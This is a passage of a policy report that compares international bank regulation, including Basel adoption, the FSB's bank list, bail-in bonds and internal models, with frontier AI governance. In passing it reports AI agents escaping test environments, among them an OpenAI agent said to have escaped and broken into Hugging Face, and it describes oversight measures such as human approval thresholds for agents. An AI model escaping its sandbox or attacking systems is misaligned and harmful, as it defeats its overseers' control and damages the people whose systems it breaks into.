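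Reviews also arrive late. The committee does not expect to publish its assessments of how the EU, Switzerland and the United States have adopted the final capital reforms until the second quarter of 2029. Its assessments of Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are due a year later.

### Compliance on paper

Reviewers in Washington and Basel mostly read the rules themselves, so a country that adopts a rule but lets its banks ignore it looks the same to them as one that enforces it. Ignoring the rule also costs the banks less than complying.

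Suppose a bank has loans of 100 and capital of 8. A company owned by the bank's controlling family owes it 10 and stops paying. If the bank admits that it will lose half of that loan, its capital falls to 3, far below the 8% minimum. If it instead lends the company enough each month to cover the interest, the loan looks healthy and the bank still reports about 8%. This can happen even where the regulation itself is sound, as long as the supervisor doesn't ask about that borrower.

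Andrew Walter, a political scientist, studied bank supervision, corporate governance and financial disclosure in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian crisis, when all four were under intense pressure to adopt Western standards. He found varying degrees of "mock" compliance, meaning largely cosmetic changes. The pressure was strongest when strict enforcement was hardest, because the depth of the crisis and the family ownership of many firms made real compliance very costly for businesses and politically difficult for governments.

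In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz measured the earlier step, whether countries adopt the rules at all. They used surveys of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee and divided each accord into its main parts.

| By 2015 | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions using at least one part | 71 | 41 |
| Average number of parts in use | 3.5 of 10 | 1.3 of 8 |

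Seventy-one jurisdictions had adopted Basel II, but that total is misleading because 18 of them had adopted only one or two parts. Just 19 let banks use internal models. All 12 respondents in the Middle East and North Africa used some of Basel II, compared with 13 of 28 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Jones and Zeitz attribute this mostly to the complexity of the standards. A supervisor needs skilled staff to check a bank's model, and risk weights that depend on credit ratings are of little use where few companies have a rating. By contrast, about 120 countries were reportedly using the much simpler Basel I by 2005. Politics also matters, because large international banks tend to gain from the advanced methods and small, thinly capitalised ones tend to lose. Countries with more internationally active banks therefore adopted more of the standards.

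The surveys were voluntary and relied on regulators' own reports, so the figures may overstate adoption. They also don't measure whether banks obeyed the rules. Selective adoption isn't always a failure, since a country with small banks that mostly take deposits and lend to local businesses may be right to skip the rules on complicated trading models.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Rich countries also adopt selectively. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups in California, and during the technology boom its deposits grew from about $62 billion at the end of 2019 to $189 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year it had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, almost as much as its shareholders' equity.

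The liquidity ratio might have exposed the problem earlier, but Silicon Valley Bank no longer had to meet it. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically face stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion of assets, and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply them to banks above $100 billion. The following year federal regulators exempted banks in that middle range from the liquidity ratio if they borrowed little in short-term markets, and Silicon Valley Bank qualified because it relied on deposits.

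On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and said it needed new capital. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, and many of the depositors knew one another. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when the authorities closed the bank.

An official review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, estimated that under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of its required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The bank would have had to act months before the run, when selling bonds and raising capital were probably easier.

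The liquidity coverage ratio would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank once the run had begun. The standard has banks plan for ordinary business customers to withdraw up to 40% of their uninsured deposits over 30 days, but Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of all its deposits in one day. Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve also blamed the bank's managers, and supervisors who had noticed weaknesses but acted too slowly.

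No one had broken an international commitment. Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, and each country decides which of its banks that covers. The committee's review of the American liquidity rule dated from July 2017, before the exemption existed. Its next review of American liquidity rules covered a different standard and appeared in July 2023, after the bank had failed. The bank also reported capital well above the minimum, so the kind of total-capital review the American Bankers Association wants would probably not have revealed the gap.

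### The EU's code of practice

The European Union comes closest to a complete route from voluntary text to binding duty for frontier AI. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks but leaves the method fairly open. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, describes one acceptable method. Developers who follow its safety chapter write down how they manage risk and test their models for dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before release and tell the office about serious incidents.

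Signing the code is voluntary, but the act gives companies reasons to sign. Until formal European technical standards exist, a company that signs can rely on the code to show that it is meeting its legal duties, and the AI Office can focus on whether the company follows it. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way and can expect more questions. The Commission must also consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

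OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the EU AI Act, much as a foreign bank in New York has to obey American law whatever its home country's position on Basel.

The Commission can also change the details without a new vote in Parliament. It can approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, and it can amend the act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. If the network of AI institutes agreed on common tests, the EU could put them into a revised code, just as it put the details of the liquidity ratio into a Commission act.

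No British or US federal regulator has an equivalent power. California has gone further. Its SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they take account of national and international standards, and to follow it. A developer that doesn't follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million. An international text on testing could therefore gain some legal force in the state where several leading developers are based, but each company would still decide how much of it to adopt.

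Outside pressures are weaker for AI than for banking. A developer that fails to meet the EU's rules can lose access to the European market, and business customers may ask for evidence of testing. But a government with loose AI rules does not pay more to borrow, and no committee of foreign officials publicly grades its laws.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It has four layers, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

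1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, names no federal agency as supervisor, and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The Basel Committee's texts have no penalties either, but the officials who sign them can write binding rules in their own countries, while the companies that signed the accord can bind only themselves.

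The wording is weak even for a promise. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both words because nobody can prove a breach of them. The pact uses "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings become the main source of AI safety standards, the arrangement will resemble a Basel Committee run by the banks.

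Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, a Brookings Institution commentary, criticises the accord for letting developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares it with the voluntary pledges that many of the same companies gave President Biden in 2023. He argues that AI agents' escapes from their test environments over the summer showed how little such safeguards had achieved, but he sees one advance in the companies' commitment to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm.

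The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the accord, arguing that letting companies choose an auditor without government licensing reduces the risk of overly prescriptive rules that harm innovation. It also argues that a public promise gives the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, grounds to punish a company that breaks it. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies described the same power as the main means of enforcement.

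That power could give the accord practical effect. But the commission would first have to learn that a company had broken its promise, and under the accord auditors report their findings to the company's own directors.

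## What the Financial Stability Board adds

The Basel Committee covers banks, and other international bodies write standards for insurers and securities markets, but risk can move between these industries. Suppose a bank sells many company loans to an investment fund and lends the fund the money to buy them. The bank's supervisor sees one loan to a fund, and the securities regulator checks that the fund describes its holdings honestly. Neither is responsible for finding out how many funds have borrowed this way, or what would happen to the banks if all the funds had to sell at once. The FSB looks for problems of this kind and asks the responsible standard-setter to deal with them.

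### From the Forum to the Board

The G7 set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, and by 2008 it had grown to 12 member countries and territories. Its members shared information and published recommendations, but had no charter and made no formal commitments. The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Under its charter, they agree to pursue financial stability, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, apply international standards and undergo peer reviews. Its plenary, which includes finance ministries as well as central banks and market regulators, decides by consensus.

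The reform of LIBOR, an interest rate that London banks estimated every day, illustrates how the FSB organises work. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on the rate, and several banks had rigged their estimates. In 2013 the G20 asked the FSB for a review. The FSB brought central banks and regulators together in a steering group, and in 2014 it recommended new rates that relied more on actual transactions. National authorities and industry groups then developed the replacements, and banks stopped setting the main dollar rates in June 2023. The FSB gave authorities in several countries a common plan, which took nine years to carry out, but it could not order anyone to change a contract.

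The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes peer reviews as an obligation of membership. Some reviews examine one country. In 2026, for example, the FSB recommended that Türkiye create rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to keep at a fixed value. Other reviews compare many countries on one subject. FSB (2025) found "significant gaps and inconsistencies" in how countries had applied its recommendations on crypto-assets. The FSB has also pressured countries outside its membership. In 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela as jurisdictions that would not cooperate with its checks on how they shared information with foreign supervisors.

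### Scoring the biggest banks

The FSB is best known for its annual list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the financial system far beyond their own countries. It published the first list in November 2011. The Basel Committee designed the scoring method. The FSB publishes the names after consulting the committee and national authorities, and those authorities impose extra requirements on the listed banks.

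The method has 13 indicators in five categories, each category worth a fifth of the score. For each indicator, the committee adds up the amounts that a large sample of banks report and works out each bank's share of the total. A share of 1% is worth 100 points. The shares below are for an imaginary bank.

| Category | What the committee measures | Bank's average share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
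| Size | All loans, investments and other commitments | 2.5% | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to and by other financial firms, and the bank's own securities | 3.0% | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of securities, underwriting and trading, which customers might struggle to get elsewhere | 1.5% | 150 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 4.0% | 400 |
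| Cross-border activity | Money owed to and by people and firms in other countries | 3.5% | 350 |

The points add up to 1,450, and dividing by five gives a score of 290. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. The committee caps the substitutability category at 500 points, because a few banks that look after other investors' securities would otherwise get very high scores from that business alone. Supervisors can also add a bank on their own judgement if they explain why.

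The score determines which of five bands, called buckets, a bank belongs to. The list below is from November 2026, and its bank names and surcharges come from Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16, including Deutsche Bank and MUFG |
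| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5, including HSBC and BNP Paribas |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The imaginary bank is in bucket 2. If it has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 billion dollars, it needs an extra 15 billion of ordinary shares and retained profits, on top of the 70 billion that Basel III already requires for the minimum and the standard buffer. Suppose it then buys more derivatives, and its complexity share rises from 4.0% to 6.2%. Its score rises to 334, which puts it in bucket 3 and adds 5 billion to the requirement. The bank has to decide whether the new business is worth the extra shareholders' money. Regulators keep the top bucket empty so that the largest banks always face a higher charge if they keep growing.

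In 2026, BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3 on the list of global systemically important banks, while MUFG of Japan moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The list has contained 29 banks every year since 2023, according to Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*. BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet its higher capital buffer requirement. MUFG can normally use its lower one immediately, though its national authority may delay this, according to Portfolio.

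The committee publishes the sample totals and each bank's 13 figures, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List* (2025), so an outsider can repeat the calculation. That makes the score easier to check than a bank's internal model. But the score measures each bank's share of the total, so it would not change if every bank doubled in size, even though the system would be more dangerous. Mehta's proposed warning index for AI has the same flaw. Banks can also lower their scores by reducing their derivatives just before the year-end reporting date. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year to make this harder.

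The Federal Reserve sets the surcharge for American banks, and its own method has usually given a higher figure than the FSB's.

The FSB published a similar list of nine insurers in 2013 and replaced it in 2022 with an approach that covers risks across the whole industry. Regulators could add a surcharge to the Basel III capital requirements for the listed banks, but insurers had no worldwide capital standard in force.

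### Debt that authorities can turn into shares

The surcharge makes a big bank less likely to fail, and in 2015 the FSB also adopted a standard for banks that fail anyway. During the 2008 crisis, governments rescued large banks partly because forcing losses on their lenders seemed too dangerous. The standard, called total loss-absorbing capacity, requires a bank on the FSB's list to issue long-term bonds whose holders know in advance that the authorities can cancel the bonds or turn them into shares. This is called a "bail-in".

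Since January 2022 the bank has needed capital and such bonds worth at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 6.75% of its total exposures, which are not risk-weighted. The imaginary bank therefore needs 180 billion dollars under the first test. Its minimum capital of 80 billion counts towards that, and it can raise the other 100 billion by selling bonds. Its buffers, worth 4% of its risk-weighted assets, or 40 billion, don't count towards the 180 billion, and they bring its total capital to 120 billion. The table shows what happens if it loses 100 billion, assuming for simplicity that its risk-weighted assets don't change.

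| In billions of dollars | Capital | Bonds that authorities can convert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 120 | 100 |
| After a loss of 100 | 20 | 100 |
| After authorities convert 80 of bonds | 100 | 20 |

With 20 billion of capital, the bank is far below its minimum and nobody wants to lend to it. The conversion brings its capital ratio back to 10%. The old shareholders have lost nearly everything, the bondholders own most of the bank, and the depositors have lost nothing. The government has not covered the loss, although the bank may still need to borrow cash from the central bank while customers regain confidence.

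Each listed bank must also have a plan for its own failure. Supervisors from the main countries where it operates meet in a crisis management group to check whether the plan would work. Negotiation also shaped the bond requirement, and banks from emerging economies, in practice the Chinese ones, got until 2028 to reach the full 18%.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

Credit Suisse was on every FSB list from 2011 to 2022. In 2017 the FSB moved it to the lowest bucket, in a round of changes reported in GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks*. Expensive scandals then damaged the trust of customers, who withdrew about 110 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022. At the end of that year the bank still reported a capital ratio of 14.1%, counting only ordinary shares and retained profits. Its capital surcharge for being on the FSB list was about 2.5 billion francs.

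On 15 March 2023 Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money, and the share price collapsed. The Swiss National Bank offered to lend Credit Suisse up to 50 billion francs, but customers kept withdrawing their money. On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, a rival, to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The National Bank promised much larger loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, wiped out about 16 billion francs of a special type of Credit Suisse bond, although the bank's shareholders, who would normally lose their money first, received something.

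FINMA had a plan ready of the kind that the FSB had spent a decade promoting. It could have turned more than 50 billion francs of other bonds into shares and kept Credit Suisse open under new owners. But Silicon Valley Bank had failed a few days earlier, and markets were nervous. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that using the plan would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

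The FSB reviewed the episode that October and concluded that its framework was sound and that a bail-in had been a workable alternative. It also found practical problems, including doubts about how to give shares to American bondholders without breaking US securities law. Critics say the standard failed its first real test on a listed bank. The FSB can reply that UBS gave up the government's guarantee in August 2023 without using it, and that private investors bore heavy losses. But nobody knows how a bail-in would have affected other banks' bonds that Monday.

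Credit Suisse lacked trust and cash more than capital, and the surcharge and convertible bonds were not designed to fix that. Switzerland also had no law that let its central bank lend to a failing bank with a government guarantee, so the government had to create one by emergency decree over the weekend. The FSB's standards call for such arrangements. In October 2026, its peer review found that members still had work to do on them, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*. A&O Shearman's *FSB 2025 resolution report* reports that the FSB also set up a task force on how to carry out a bail-in.

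The next list dropped Credit Suisse and moved UBS up a bucket, as Anue鉅亨's *FBS調整全球重要銀行名單 總數下滑至29家* reported. Switzerland now had one very large bank instead of two large ones.

### Does the Board have any power?

When the FSB began, US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner called it a fourth pillar of global economic institutions, beside the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The political scientist Eric Helleiner disagrees in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), arguing that the FSB has little power of its own. It has a small staff and cannot compel its members to act, and their commitments leave governments wide discretion. Helleiner thinks this suited the large countries, which wanted to look united after the crisis but did not want a strong international regulator interfering at home.

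The convertible bonds are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because the big banks that had to meet the full requirement by 2022 did so. They sold the bonds because national supervisors required them to, but the supervisors had first agreed on a common amount at the FSB. Without that agreement, each country would have worried about putting its own banks at a disadvantage. Helleiner's account better describes cases where members lose interest after signing.

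The FSB's own evidence supports him on this point. In 2025 South Africa, then chair of the G20, asked for a review of how well members had carried out the reforms agreed after the crisis. A small group from the plenary did the work under Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, so the members were judging their own record. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) covered 15 years of reforms, including Basel III and the rules for systemically important banks, derivatives, investment funds and crypto-assets.

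The interim report's main finding, according to a Financial Stability Board (FSB) press release, was that "full, timely and consistent implementation" had "not been completely achieved". The FSB's separate crypto review, published the same month, reported significant gaps. In the foreword to its annual report for 2025, the FSB acknowledged that the implementation review had also "revealed a slowdown in implementation" (FSB 2026). A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* points out that implementation fell short even though the FSB and the standard-setters were actively monitoring their members. Publishing which members are late does not seem to be enough to secure full implementation, at least once the crisis has faded.

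When the review began, the Financial Stability Board expected a final report in 2026 that would assess its monitoring tools and recommend changes. In October 2026 it published a second report, which it called the "2026 report". *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) says the FSB used this report to examine whether it designs its policies so that members can easily implement them. Better design should help with future rules, but it is less useful when a government understands an existing rule and does not want to apply it.

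By then the United States chaired the G20 and had its own requests, including one for principles to make financial regulation more efficient and more focused on the main risks. The FSB published a draft for comment the same month. South Africa had asked why countries were slow to apply the rules, and a year later the FSB was also working on ways to streamline them. The principles could be sensible, but the change shows how much the FSB's agenda depends on its most powerful members.

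### A Geotechnology Stability Board

In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a version of the FSB for artificial intelligence. *The AI Power Paradox*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, calls for three overlapping arrangements. The first is a scientific body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to advise governments on what AI can do and what risks it brings. Under the second, the big powers, above all the United States and China, would negotiate limits on the spread of dangerous systems, as they once did for nuclear weapons. The third, the counterpart to the FSB, is a Geotechnology Stability Board that would respond when AI disrupts relations between countries or spreads harm across borders.

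Bremmer and Suleyman call their approach "technoprudential", after the macroprudential rules that protect the whole financial system, not only individual banks. Their board would work with national regulators and standard-setters to prevent or contain AI crises. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, which they compare to systemically important banks. They want it to stop companies from escaping the rules by moving their legal home to a lenient country.

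Suleyman was running an AI developer, Inflection AI, when he wrote this, and he had an interest in giving companies a prominent role. The FSB consults banks but gives them no seat in its plenary. An AI board would almost certainly need the developers' technical knowledge, but it could get that by consulting them and hiring experts, and leave decisions to public officials.

A more basic difficulty is that the FSB depends on other institutions to act on its findings. When it finds a weakness in banking, it can turn to the Basel Committee, whose members supervise banks and can order them to act. A Geotechnology Stability Board would have to rely on the network of AI institutes, most of which have no authority over developers. It could publish a list of systemically important AI companies, scored by their share of users, the number of essential services that depend on them and how easily customers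 could switch. Developers would have to report the data, which seems achievable. But there is no common safety requirement to raise for the highest-scoring companies, so the list would be in much the same position as the FSB's list of insurers.

The board could be useful sooner in an emergency. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*. If a similar attack reached hospitals in several countries, officials would need to know whom to call and what the developer had already found out. The crisis management groups for banks offer a model, since their members meet and rehearse before a crisis. Contact details would let the board warn people about a runaway model, but someone would still need the legal power to make its developer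 switch it off. With Credit Suisse, FINMA could cancel the bank's bonds, and the Swiss government could rewrite the law in a weekend.

### What the FSB can ask about AI

The FSB has studied AI in finance since 2017. Its 2024 report, summarised in Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*, listed several ways AI could make the financial system less stable. For example, many banks might depend on the same few suppliers, or similar models might lead them all to sell the same assets. The report also mentioned AI systems that do not stay within legal and ethical limits. The FSB asked authorities to collect better data and check whether existing rules were adequate.

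After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which experts thought posed significant cybersecurity challenges for banks, regulators and international standard-setters stepped up their warnings about AI in finance, according to Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). In June 2026 the FSB published non-binding draft guidance on AI for financial firms and gave them until early July to comment.

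In the August letter that urged governments to make the safe release of AI models a priority, Bailey (2026), the FSB's chair, also asked financial firms to make sure that they and their key technology suppliers could keep operating and recover after an attack, but he made no direct request of developers. He worried that financial firms depended on a handful of technology companies, and that the high share prices of AI-related companies could fall sharply while investors were borrowing heavily.

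His October letter was mainly a covering note for reports to the G20, including the final version of the AI guidance. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes the guidance's 12 "sound practices". Four cover how a firm's board and senior managers set its approach to AI and oversee its use. The other eight cover the life of an AI system from first proposal to retirement, including how the firm assesses risk and chooses the technology. The FSB wrote that avoiding AI also has risks, since a bank without it may be slower to detect a cyberattack.

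The FSB's draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final version dropped this and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now decide in advance when an agent must stop and ask for approval. For instance, a bank might let an agent pay a $500 bill but require a person to approve any payment above $10,000. The revision took about four months, while Basel standards usually take years, but it was also much easier because nobody had to agree on a binding number.

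Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the FSB mostly collected practices already in use at leading banks and insurers and created no new international standard. The analysis still expects supervisors to use these practices. A bank examiner who finds an AI agent making large payments without approval can ask why the bank ignored the FSB's advice and order changes under existing law.

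| What the FSB might want | From a bank | From an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for an agent's riskiest actions | Supervisors can require it | The developer may add controls because banks ask for them |
| Protection against AI-driven cyberattacks | Supervisors can order tests and repairs | Banks can demand help and information in their contracts |
| Safety tests before a model's release | A bank can refuse to use an untested model | The FSB can only ask governments to act |

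The FSB could have some indirect influence over AI developers through their contracts with banks. If supervisors in 24 jurisdictions told banks to buy AI only from developers who report security failures promptly, developers would have a good reason to comply. But the demands would have to relate to banking. A bank can reasonably ask whether a model leaks customers' data, but it has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

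Some financial authorities have direct powers over suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets EU authorities inspect technology companies they have designated as critical to finance, and fine those that don't cooperate. The first 19 companies, designated in November 2025, include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. Britain has a similar law. The FSB could encourage more of its members to adopt such powers and use them on the main AI developers, though these powers too would cover only the services that financial firms use.

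The FSB has gone beyond finance before. In 2015, at the G20's request, it set up a task force under the businessman Michael Bloomberg to decide what companies should tell investors about their climate risks. The task force's 2017 recommendations applied to oil producers and carmakers as well as banks. They were voluntary, but Britain and several other countries later made versions of them compulsory. The FSB could do this because investors and lenders need the information, and because some of its members regulate what listed companies publish.

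A similar task force could ask AI developers to publish their safety incidents, test results and dependence on particular suppliers. It would have the most influence over publicly traded companies, and a PYMNTS headline in October mentioned Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Securities regulators could punish a listed developer that misled investors about a danger, but they could not stop it from releasing the model once it had disclosed the danger accurately.

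## When the regulated firms know more than the regulator

A bank's staff know its loans and trades better than any supervisor does. In the 1990s the Basel Committee used that knowledge by letting large banks calculate part of their own capital requirements. AI developers likewise know more about their models than governments do, and so far they have done most of the testing themselves.

### How the banks' models entered the rules

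Around 1990 the big trading banks built statistical models so their managers could estimate how much the banks might lose. The usual measure was value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private club of bankers, officials and economists, recommended value at risk to everyone who dealt in derivatives. The chairman of JPMorgan led the study, and the following year his bank published its own method for anyone to use.

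The Basel Committee had proposed a fixed table of charges for market risk that April. Banks complained that the table ignored how a gain on one position can offset a loss on another, and that they would have to run one system for their managers and a second for their supervisors. The committee gave way in 1995. Its market-risk amendment of January 1996 let banks use their own models if the national supervisor approved them.

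Under the amendment, a bank estimated the loss that it should exceed in only one ten-day period in a hundred, and held at least three times that amount in capital. A bank with an estimate of 20 million therefore needed 60 million. Supervisors then counted the days on which the bank lost more than its model's one-day forecast. With a sound model, this should happen two or three times in 250 trading days. If it happened up to four times, the multiplier stayed at three. If it happened ten or more times, the multiplier rose to four, and the same bank needed 80 million.

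Banks wanted similar treatment for loans, and in 1998 two trade associations, the Institute of International Finance and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, published reports asking for it. The committee concluded in 1999 that it could not yet accept full models of loan portfolios, because banks had too little data and supervisors had no good way to check the results. A trading model makes 250 forecasts a year, while a loan model forecasts a whole year at a time, and testing it may require a recession. The compromise was the Basel II formula, which relies on each bank's own estimates of default.

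### What German loan records showed

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 gave economists an unusually good way to check those estimates. Large banks switched to the new method one loan portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. For several years, therefore, two large banks might lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default, but only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold. The other bank's loan was in a portfolio still waiting for approval.

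In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared such estimates using German central bank records up to 2012. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not. A cut of that size, from a 1% to a 0.75% chance of default, reduces the capital for the 100 million company loan described earlier from 7.4 million to about 6.6 million. The economists roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for all the loans under the banks' models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

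The banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by the models, so they seem to have known that these loans were risky. Banks that were short of capital understated the risk more. The understatement was also larger for borrowers who looked safe, where a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital. It was larger, too, under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

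The banks did not simply lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio switched. The trouble came with new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, the models underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than they did for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. (The law takes its name from Charles Goodhart, who later wrote the history of the Basel Committee.)

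In the study, banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller banks that kept the standard weights, so the rule helped the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The study covers one country, can't show what anyone at the banks intended, and leaves open whether the extra lending was worth the risk.

### The same loans, different capital

In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly ranked the borrowers in the same order but disagreed about how risky they were overall. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, that disagreement alone could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though 22 of the 32 banks were within one point. In a separate exercise on trading models, banks' capital calculations for one diversified portfolio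 ranged from about €13 million to €34 million.

The committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights was legitimate, because it reflected real differences in their assets. But an investor comparing two published ratios could not tell how much of the gap came from such differences.

High reported capital ratios had already proved a poor guide to failure in 2008. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Wachovia and Washington Mutual were the five largest American institutions to fail or be forced into mergers that year. Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott wrote in the *Financial Times* in 2009 that the five had last reported total capital ratios between 12.3% and 16.1%. Wachovia and Washington Mutual, the two commercial banks, still used the Basel I weights, so internal models can't fully explain the high ratios.

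A clearer example is Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender whose supervisor approved its use of Basel II models in June 2007, cutting the capital it needed against home loans. In July it raised its interim dividend by 30%, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The immediate cause was that Northern Rock could no longer borrow in the markets, but it had decided to pay out capital only weeks before it needed the confidence of lenders and depositors.

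Economists have also tested whether a simple leverage ratio predicts bank failure better than a risk-weighted ratio. Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani studied data on American banks from 1988 to 1993 for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Simple ratios predicted failure about as well as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years, but the risk-weighted ratio did somewhat better over longer periods. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, examined about 100 large banks and found that leverage ratios at the end of 2006 helped predict which banks would fail in the crisis, while risk-weighted ratios did not.

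Part of the leverage ratio's success may be temporary. Before 2008 most countries did not regulate it, so most banks had no reason to manipulate it. Since Basel III made it a requirement, banks have had the same incentive to manipulate it that they have with the risk weights.

### Did the banks capture the committee?

Some scholars see the use of internal models as regulatory capture, meaning that the committee came to serve the interests of the banks it regulated. Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, makes this case in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), arguing that large international banks shaped Basel II at the expense of smaller banks and developing countries because they reached the committee first. The large banks, working mainly through the Institute of International Finance, gained access while the committee's main ideas were still open. Smaller banks and developing countries arrived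 later, when they could change little except details.

A trial calculation by 26 American banks, published in 2005, fits his account. The committee had aimed to keep the overall level of required capital roughly the same. Under the new rules, the banks' total requirement would have fallen by 15.5%, and half of the banks would have had cuts of about 26% or more. American regulators were worried enough to delay Basel II and add limits on how far requirements could fall.

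The political scientist Kevin Young drew on interviews and archives in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) and concluded that claims of capture are overstated. Bank lobbyists had plenty of access to the Basel Committee but often failed to get what they wanted. The committee refused to accept full models of loan portfolios, and it kept a capital charge for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failure, that banks had fought. Banks did win some arguments. In October 2003, for example, the committee agreed to stop charging capital for expected losses on loans, a change that American banks in particular had wanted.

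Lall looks mainly at who gained from the accord, and Young at what happened to particular requests. Both can be right, because banks could lose many arguments over details within a framework built around their own method. But supervisors also had their own reasons to like the models, since they had spent a decade watching banks exploit the crude weights of Basel I. Supervisors used the same mathematics as the banks and could make the same mistakes without any lobbying.

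### How supervisors reduced their dependence on banks

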